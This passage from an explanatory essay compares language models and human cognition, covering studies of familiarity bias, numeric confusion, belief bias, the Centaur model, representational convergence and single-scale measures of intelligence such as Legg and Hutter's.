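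Leading models, including reasoning models, did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they reused steps from the famous solution. Malek and colleagues then rewrote some of the easy puzzles in new settings, such as football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these than on the easy puzzles that looked like the famous ones. The models could therefore often handle the logic, and they went wrong partly because the easy puzzles resembled a familiar text.

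*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best model solved nearly all of the originals but did much worse on the altered ones. Many of the wrong answers were correct for the original puzzle.

These studies fit the prediction that models will drift towards familiar text, but not all errors on easy tasks have that cause. Malek and colleagues also found that models failed more often as a task got longer, even though no single step got harder. A small chance of error at each step can explain this. If each step is 99% reliable, a task with 100 steps will succeed only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

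### Numbers as strings and as quantities

People use digits both to count things and to name them. For example, 911 can be a number of bricks or an emergency telephone number. A model that predicts text has to handle both uses and may mix them up. 785 is close to 791 in size, but its spelling is closer to that of 685, which differs by only one digit.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures: how many digits must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one number into the other, and the difference in size on a logarithmic scale, which treats 10 and 20 as being as far apart as 100 and 200. On average, size alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, digit changes alone for about 21%,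 and the two together for 73%. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of digit changes but did not remove it.

The researchers then tested whether this mixture could cause a practical mistake. A model had to choose which of two test tubes had a chemical concentration closer to the target of about 785 parts per million.

| Test tube | Digits that differ from 785 | Difference in size |
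|---|---|---|
| 685 parts per million | 1 | 100 |
| 791 parts per million | 2 | 6 |

The right choice is 791. The researchers repeated the question with thousands of sets of numbers constructed the same way, and gave the options in both orders.

| Model | Wrong choices, three-digit numbers | Wrong choices, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
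| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

All six models in this study made some wrong choices, but the best ones rarely did. With three-digit numbers, GPT-4o chose wrongly only two or three times in about 13,000 questions. The smaller Llama was wrong more than a third of the time, but it has only 8 billion weights and was never a leading system. Griffiths's statement that leading AI systems make this kind of error is therefore true of this study, but misleading about how often they make it. Marjieh and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and they note that reasoning might change the results.

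How much a model's similarity ratings mixed spelling with size was also a poor guide to its mistakes. Spelling alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in those of the larger Llama, which nevertheless made hundreds of times as many wrong choices. GPT-4o may have been better at recognising from the context that it should compare the numbers by size. A question about concentrations has only one reasonable answer, unlike "how similar are these numbers?" The study is good evidence that learning from text leaves models with two ways of comparing numbers, but weaker evidence that this causes errors in capable models.

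### What reinforcement learning and code tools change

Training on next-word prediction biases a model towards what people usually write, but reinforcement learning can counteract this bias. If the reward depends on a correct count, a model that answers 30 for a list of 29 letters gets no reward, however common the number 30 is. Reasoning also lets a model break a task into small steps, such as decoding one letter at a time. In the counting example, working in steps strengthens the evidence for the right answer enough that the bias towards common answers rarely matters.

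The benefit depends on what developers reward and how they do it. In the tests by Malek and colleagues, two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had to count how often one character appeared in a passage, with five attempts at each. o1 succeeded on every passage, while R1 succeeded on 5% of the shorter ones and none of the longer ones. Counting characters is a somewhat unfair test of systems that read tokens, but o1 reads tokens too. Accuracy is harder to reward directly when no program can check it, for example when judging whether a summary has kept an unusual detail, so a bias towards ordinary text may last longer in such tasks.

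Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple paper, reported that reasoning models failed at a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, although they could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed far more moves. The researchers concluded that success depended more on which solutions the models had learned than on how much computation a puzzle required. Critics found serious faults in the experiment, including that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the paper is weak evidence on its own.

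In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models still perform "approximate retrieval", in which the text they write before answering helps them produce something similar to solutions in their training data. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Reasoning models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so they can combine what they retrieve into results that nobody had written down. They could still be biased towards familiar text, since a system that makes discoveries can also do worse on some rare tasks than on common ones.

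Code tools avoid the bias in a different way. A program that counts letters is as accurate when the answer is 29 as when it is 30. In informal tests, McCoy and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks. They see this as support for their approach, which predicts that unlikely answers will be hard for a text predictor but not for Python.

However, a model has to recognise that a program would help and then write the right one, and it could fail at either step on an unfamiliar task. In 2023 Wu and colleagues found that models were worse at working out what Python code would do when they had to assume that list positions start at 1 instead of the usual 0. Code also can't help a model that has misunderstood the question.

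### Lasting traits or passing faults?

Many of the particular failures did not last. A 2023 version of GPT-4 almost always failed to form acronyms from the second letters of words, but about 15 months later o1 almost always succeeded. McCoy and colleagues avoided presenting the GPT-4 results as a list of things AI can't do, partly because such a list would soon be wrong.

The tendency behind the failures has lasted longer. It appeared in models of different sizes from several companies, and it persisted despite step-by-step prompting and the reasoning training of 2024. The counting example suggests that better estimates of how well an answer fits the question make errors rarer, but that the remaining errors should still lean towards common answers. If so, a current model might show the effect only on tasks hard enough that it fails fairly often.

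The theory can be tested on tasks hard enough that a model makes many mistakes. On easier tasks it may be impossible to refute, because a missing effect can always be explained by saying the task was too easy. If a model made many mistakes on a hard task, and they were no more common when the right answer was unlikely, output probability would not be affecting that model on that task. Researchers could test this on the newest models by lengthening the cipher messages or the lists until accuracy fell to around 50%.

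### Prediction or hindsight?

Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories also applies to explanations of a model's errors, but the original experiments mostly avoid the problem. The researchers derived the direction of each effect from the training task, and for several tasks they measured frequency in web text independently of the models' scores. They also predicted that input probability would matter less than the other two factors, which would not follow from a vague story about familiarity.

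The approach predicted less about o1. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might weaken the effects, while training on next-word prediction might preserve them. The effects weakened somewhat but persisted, and the researchers concluded that this supported their approach. But it would also have been easy to explain if the effects had disappeared or stayed the same. When a system has several phases of training, the approach needs a way to estimate in advance how much each phase will matter, and nobody has yet provided one.

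A question that spread online in early 2026 shows how tempting hindsight can be. The question is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posed the question tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk.

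*BrainBench* (2026) attributes errors such as advising someone to walk to a nearby car wash to training, since a model has read many examples in which walking is the sensible way to cover a short distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) blames "salience bias", meaning the stated distance draws attention away from the unstated need for the car. Both explanations are plausible. But people presumably also write about driving to a car wash far more often than walking to one, so if the chatbots had said to drive, the explanation based on training could have accounted for that too.

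An experiment in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) is more informative because it varied the question. It compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer. At 100 metres, every model except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question. As the distance grew, all seven shifted towards driving, much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, as though it were one consideration to be weighed against the distance, but it should have ruled out walking altogether.

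The answer also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer in all 100 trials when a short prompt told it to reason in a structured way. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. How common an answer is in training text would not, by itself, have predicted such a large difference.

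The approach is most useful when it predicts which wrong answer a model will give, as well as when the model will fail. For example, it predicts that a model given a sentence with one odd word will replace that word with a more ordinary one, and that a model given an altered version of a famous puzzle will give the solution to the original. A tester can write down the predicted answer before running the model, then count how often it appears among the errors.

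## Where language models and people think alike, and how to compare them fairly

Griffiths assumes that minds with different problems and limits will find different solutions. Language models are a useful test of this assumption because their limits differ from ours but they learn mostly from what people have written.

Two systems can be alike in their answers, errors or inner processes, and similarity in one doesn't guarantee similarity in the others. If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 = 56, their teacher learns little about how they got there. If both write 54, the teacher has more reason to suspect a common cause, because they could have made many other mistakes. Even then, the pupils may have reached 54 by different processes, since one may have confused 7 × 8 with 6 × 9 and the other may have copied the answer.

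### Believable conclusions

In the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers," the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The same reasoning would prove that mice are insects, since both need oxygen. People often accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and sometimes reject a valid one if they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias.

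Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models newly written arguments, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. The arguments that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models.

The researchers also used a puzzle with four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check it. The right choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. They usually do better when the rule is familiar, such as one requiring anyone drinking alcohol to be at least 21. Three of the five models also did clearly better with realistic rules.

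The models may have learned this bias toward believable conclusions from human mistakes in their training text. Or they may have developed the same shortcut independently, since believable conclusions are often correct. Being trained to predict likely text would also tilt a model toward believable conclusions. These experiments can't distinguish between the explanations.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten models. They found a direction for validity in each model's internal space by subtracting its average internal state when it judged an argument invalid from its average state when it judged one valid. They also found a direction for judging statements true or false, and the two were fairly similar (0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Adding the "true"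 direction to a model's internal state could make it call an invalid argument valid. In these models, judgements of truth and validity partly depend on the same internal signal. The most influential account of the human bias is that a fast, intuitive process competes with a slower, analytical one, and nobody has shown that the shared signal in models is equivalent to that competition.

Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias, and the best models show almost none of it. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models. The four most accurate were right at least 97.5% of the time, even when logic and belief conflicted. Few people reason that consistently, so at least on this task, the models became less like people as they improved.

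### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues, including Griffiths, introduced Centaur, a model designed to predict what people do in almost any psychology experiment. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

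The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured error with the same kind of loss that developers use to train language models, where lower is better. A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialist psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
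| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur also predicted people's moves in economic games much better than the moves of an artificial player (64% against 35%), as human participants had in the original study. This suggests it had learned something particular to human behaviour.

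Critics doubt that Centaur learned how people think. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes tests on four of the experiments with the instructions removed. Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four, and on two when it was given only the list of a participant's choices. Much of its success may therefore come from patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. But Centaur did worse without the instructions, so it was making some use of them.

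In another condition, the testers replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur did not obey, and the testers took this as a failure to understand. This is a weaker criticism, because the transcript went on to show a person who pressed other keys, and a good predictor of that person should have ignored the order too. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) makes the more basic point that Centaur's task is always to continue a story about somebody taking part in an experiment, never to take part itself.

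Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy" of inferring human-like processes from human-level behaviour. They gave other language models a description of how one of Centaur's tasks worked, and these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without any training on the task. A model can also predict people's choices without sharing their limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

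Prediction can still help with explanation. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find choices that a simple rule for comparing two products had failed to predict, then revised the rule until it predicted as well as Centaur. Psychologists can read and test the revised rule, unlike Centaur.

The original Llama is perhaps more informative about the effect of niches. It was trained on a vast amount of human text, yet on average it predicted people slightly worse than the specialist models. Centaur's advantage came from being trained to predict human choices, as the teleological approach would lead us to expect.

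### Do different networks converge?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The list is like a position on a map, where a photograph of a dog might lie close to one of a wolf and far from one of a bus. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

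One way to test this is to give a vision model some pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, the tester lists its ten nearest neighbours on the vision model's map, does the same for the caption on the language model's map, and counts how many items are on both lists. With 1,001 items, unrelated maps would share 1% of neighbours on average, because each list contains 10 of the 1,000 other items. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest overlap was about 16%, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

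Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many measures of similarity give higher scores to large networks even when there is no real relation between them. This is partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and two with 80 layers each allow 6,400, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for it, measures that compare whole maps no longer showed much convergence, but the overlap between neighbours still grew.

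Researchers still disagree about how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items on each map. More capable models agreed more on these links too, though much less on exact distances. Similarly, two maps of a country can show the same towns as neighbours but give different distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the correction for luck could have removed a real trend in the measures that compare whole maps.

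The best-supported claim is therefore that capable networks increasingly represent the same things as related. This counts against a strong version of the premise, because networks trained on different tasks seem to reach partly similar solutions, as crows and apes may have done. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the networks share an environment that people had already organised. These studies also compare models with each other, so they are only indirect evidence that any model represents the world as people do.

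### Patterns that people can't see

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, gave some of the clearest early evidence that AI systems and people differ. Someone can alter a picture of a dog so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet a classifier labels it a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues investigated why changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. They made such changes to thousands of pictures so that a classifier would put each one in a randomly chosen category, and then labelled each picture with that category. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures correctly recognised about 63% of unaltered ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help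 to tell dogs from cats.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes such features as superficial. The features are superficial for an animal that has to recognise a dog in the dark or from behind, but they were a good solution for a classifier that only had to label pictures from one collection.

Accuracy alone can't reveal this sort of difference. Suppose a person and a network each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 81 pictures and both wrong on 1, so they will agree on 82 by chance. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

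error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they share five of their ten errors, both are right on 85 pictures and both are wrong on 5. Their agreement is 90%, and their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 0 would mean they fail on the same pictures no more often than chance predicts.

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to people and networks. Networks with different designs tended to fail on the same pictures, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. The following year the team found that training on far larger picture collections often brought networks closer to people, although a substantial gap remained.

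### CogGym

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), again including Griffiths, made a much broader comparison that September in *COGGYM*. They gave 50 language models 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on common sense. The questions included how much someone is to blame for an accident, what a speaker meant and where a moving object will go. Many of these have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' average answers followed people's.

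They used R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for. For comparison, they split the human participants into random halves and estimated how well one group of people predicts another.

| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | People's R² |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can automatically reward correct proofs and programs, but not human-like judgements about blame. If so, the slower progress is another result of what models are rewarded for in training.

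The results do not support the idea that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from people because it reasons better. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also resembled people more closely in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Careless experiments are not the main cause of the differences either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers had an average R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

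The human figures are a demanding standard, though, because they describe the average of many people, which smooths out individual quirks. A randomly chosen person would probably match that average less well than another group does. The study's newest models date from April 2026, so its figures may also understate how closely the best models of late 2026 match people.

### A missing ability or an unsuitable test?

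Macphail's warning that an animal may fail a test for reasons other than low intelligence also applies to machines. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on dogs. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to look behind the screen, so early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Several other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

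Language models had a comparable problem with large sums. Many take in long numbers in groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. This makes addition awkward, because the groups in the answer may not line up with those in the question.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 765 432 1 | 456 789 0 | 122 222 11 |
| From the right | 7 654 321 | 4 567 890 | 12 222 211 |

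When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the sum depends only on the matching group in each number being added and a possible carry. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse used commas to make models group digits this way, and the models became much more accurate, so they had been better at addition than their earlier scores suggested.

A high score can be just as misleading. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if he could not see his questioner or if the questioner did not know the answer. People had been moving slightly, without realising it, when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to read these movements as a signal to stop, rather than to do arithmetic.

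### A procedure, and a case

These examples suggest a short procedure for testing a claim about a model:

1. Write down what the model should do if the claim is true, and what else could produce the same result.
2. If the model fails, change parts of the test that have nothing to do with the ability, as Singh and Strouse did with commas.
3. If it succeeds, remove any clues that could give away the answer without the ability, as Pfungst did by keeping the questioner out of Hans's sight, and see whether it still succeeds.
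4. Give people the same items and compare errors as well as scores.
5. Before claiming that the process is the same, change something inside the model and check that its behaviour changes as predicted.

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias in language models as the gap between a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree and its accuracy when the two conflict. By this measure, 12 of their 14 models had the bias.

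The first step reveals another possible cause, which is that invalid arguments were unevenly split between the two groups. Half of the 160 arguments used nonsense words, and the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument without considering the conclusion would therefore score 78% on the "agree" group and 26% on the "conflict" group, so a 52-point gap could appear without any influence from belief.

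The published figures also show how often each model accepted valid and invalid arguments. One can use these rates to calculate the gap that a model with the same rates would have if it ignored whether conclusions were believable.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | 47 | 43 |
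| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0.3% | 28 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −14 | −25 |

The two largest gaps in the table come almost entirely from a tendency to reject arguments. Gemma may well have had the ordinary belief bias, even though its negative gap suggested the opposite, because it accepted so many arguments that its gap should have been even further below zero.

A fairer test needs about the same proportion of valid arguments whether the conclusions are believable or not. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a set balanced in this way, and their results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, support the claim.

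| Argument | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98% | 100% |

The model did worse whenever logic and belief conflicted. A habit of rejecting arguments would not explain this, because it would lower accuracy on all valid arguments and raise it on all invalid ones. The second column is an example of step 2. The model could judge most of these arguments correctly when the test let it work through them before answering, so its immediate answers understated its logical ability.

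For step 4, Lampinen and colleagues found that people and earlier models tended to have trouble with the same arguments. For step 5, Bertolazzi and colleagues changed models' verdicts by altering their internal signal for truth. No one has done a comparable experiment on people, so the evidence supports a shared error but doesn't establish whether the same process causes it in both.

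## Whether intelligence has one scale, and what "superhuman" can mean

Comparing errors can show how closely a machine resembles a person, but people often want to know which is more intelligent. That question assumes that both can be placed on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this assumption the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent systems can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI progresses from "narrow" systems that do one job, through human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), to superintelligence.

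Griffiths rejected the linear model in a Guardian essay of 3 May 2026. He argued that intelligence is unlike height, so AI systems will be better than people in some ways and worse in others. Anyone can see which of two people is taller, but if one is better at chess and the other at calming a crying child, no single scale combines the two abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that every pair of minds can be ranked, but a weaker reason to expect that AI will always be worse than people at something.

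### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider intelligence more general if it can reach a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. To turn this into one number, a researcher would have to list the types of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the scores. Each step involves a choice, so one reasonable scheme might give a system a score of 3.56 and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score.

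They also object to using people as the standard. Apes seem to have general intelligence although they can't spell. People can't sense electric fields in water, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. A list of tasks that people care about covers only a small part of what a mind could do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as people do, and they expect AI to be "strange". A strange intelligence is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Even within one subject, it can combine rare insight with mistakes that few people would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as its architecture differs from the brain's.

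Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, had described something similar, which she called "savant systems". A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds, but it invents facts and tends to agree with its user. She counts chatbots as general intelligences because they combine material from many subjects. She does not count them as "strict AGI", which would match the abilities of a normal person. To get an exact match, developers would have to make chatbots worse at some tasks. She concludes that superintelligence could arrive without any human-like AI before it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, though they note that many autistic people object to the idea of savants.

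In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt that intelligence is a single thing. They see it as a label for a mixture of traits that helped human ancestors survive. In people, skilled tool use goes with planning and counting because children develop these abilities together, but a sea otter that uses tools may not be able to plan or count. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *The New Atlantis*, goes further, claiming that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

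Blaise Agüera y Arcas disagrees with at least part of this picture. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he finds it hard to see how today's AI is not already general, since "narrow" originally described programs for single tasks such as reading handwriting. His point is about breadth, and it is compatible with a system attempting thousands of kinds of task and doing some well and others badly.

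### When many abilities allow a ranking

Kelly's claim goes too far. A decathlon combines ten events with a points table that officials chose, and a different table would sometimes produce a different winner. But an athlete who won all ten events would win under any table that gave more points for better results. The same applies to minds, as these invented scores show:

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
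|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 95 | 97 |
| Writing software | 50 | 90 | 92 |
| Folding laundry | 90 | 30 | 93 |
| Noticing that a friend is upset | 85 | 60 | 88 |

The person and Machine A have no natural ranking. If all four tasks count equally, the machine leads 68.75 to 66.25, but if laundry counts double, the person leads 71 to 61. Machine B beats both of them no matter how much each task counts.

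Having many dimensions can therefore prevent a ranking, but doesn't have to. Griffiths's comparison with height supports the claim that AI and people could each be better than the other at something. Whether this happens depends on facts about machines, such as what developers can train them to do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. One of the paper's hypothetical systems is below the typical person on some faculties, and another beats everyone in the sample on all ten. The framework thus treats intelligence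 as multidimensional but still allows a machine to outperform people overall.

The answer also depends on how finely a tester divides the tasks. If a machine had a 90% chance of beating people at any given task, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 35% chance of beating them at all of ten tasks, but only about a 0.003% chance at all of a hundred. Real abilities are not independent, and developers work on the weak ones, so the true chances should be higher. Still, it is much easier for AI to lead on ten broad faculties than on every task anyone can name.

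### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

Critics often target the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote its definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition does not require a single scale. Machine B would satisfy it if its leads were large and the four tasks were the only domains of interest. The word "virtually" also allows a few exceptions, so a human advantage at some minor task would not refute a claim of superintelligence.

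The critics have a better case against other passages in the book. Bostrom describes a machine that rises from below a human baseline to match one person, then humanity as a whole, which suggests a climb up one scale. He also wrote that the best AI of the time was far below people "on any reasonable metric". That claim does not require a unique scale either, only that people come out ahead under every reasonable weighting of the tasks. This was plausible in 2014 but is much less so now that machines lead people by a wide margin on some tasks and trail them on others, since the order then depends on the metric.

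### Legg and Hutter's single measure

The most ambitious attempt at one scale comes from Legg and Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

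Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe, so it includes chess, mazes, and infinitely many games that nobody has invented.

Legg and Hutter could not give all environments equal weight because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects 10 will usually do better in the environments that Legg and Hutter's measure weights most heavily.

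A toy version with three environments shows how the measure works:

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing two buttons in turn | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A small maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.075 |

The learner scores about 77 times as much as the chess program. Describing chess actually takes far more than 10 bits, so the weight of chess would be much smaller than in the table. Legg and Hutter likewise gave a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They scored it below a basic program that records which actions have led to reward.

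*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the preference for simplicity makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. Much of what distinguishes a good doctor from a bad one would hardly count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A biologist might instead weight problems by how often they arise in a species' niche and how much depends on solving them, but this would give a separate scale for every niche. Memory for thousands of hiding places, for example, would count for a great deal in a nutcracker's niche and very little in a pigeon's.

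Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in a few bits. Theorists call the chosen language the reference machine. Changing it alters every K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This matters little for a rough estimate of complexity, but in Legg and Hutter's formula a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

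Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the agent does nothing. To build such a machine, they gave a very short program to an environment in which any departure from that agent's behaviour ends all rewards for ever. Conversely, AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum if the test uses a different one. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but report that nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural.

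Legg and Joel Veness had already tried a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They accepted that some reference machines cause problems, but expected a simple one to work. They used random programs in a very small programming language as environments for several learning agents. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the language did not alter the overall pattern. This suggests that the exact choice of language matters little when agents differ mainly in how well they learn. But when a person and a machine have opposite strengths, a modest change in weights can reverse their order. Legg also co-wrote the 2026 DeepMind framework, which reports a profile instead of a single score.

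### Why "no free lunch" does not protect people

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no system can be good at everything. David Wolpert proved such results for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search methods in 1997. For any two methods a and b, it states that

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summed over all problems f.

Here m is the number of different options the method has tried, and d is the sequence of results it got. In words, if every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average.

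A simple learning problem is to predict whether a light will be on or off each day. Over three days there are eight possible histories. One forecaster predicts that the third day will be the same as the second, and another predicts that it will be different. Each is right in exactly four of the eight histories, so neither is better on average. But if the light actually stays the same from one day to the next 90% of the time, the first forecaster is right 90% of the time and the second only 10%.

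The theorems depend on counting every possible problem equally, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern. For example, fewer than 1 in 500 of the possible lists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions can be described in even 10 fewer bits than the list itself, so the rest contain almost nothing to learn. Actual problems are full of patterns, such as winter following autumn, unsupported objects falling, and sentences having grammar. A method that suits these patterns can beat another method on every problem that anyone meets.

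The theorems also apply to people. A person does no better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. If a machine beat people at everything they care about, the theorems would imply only that people did better on other problems, which might never matter to anyone.

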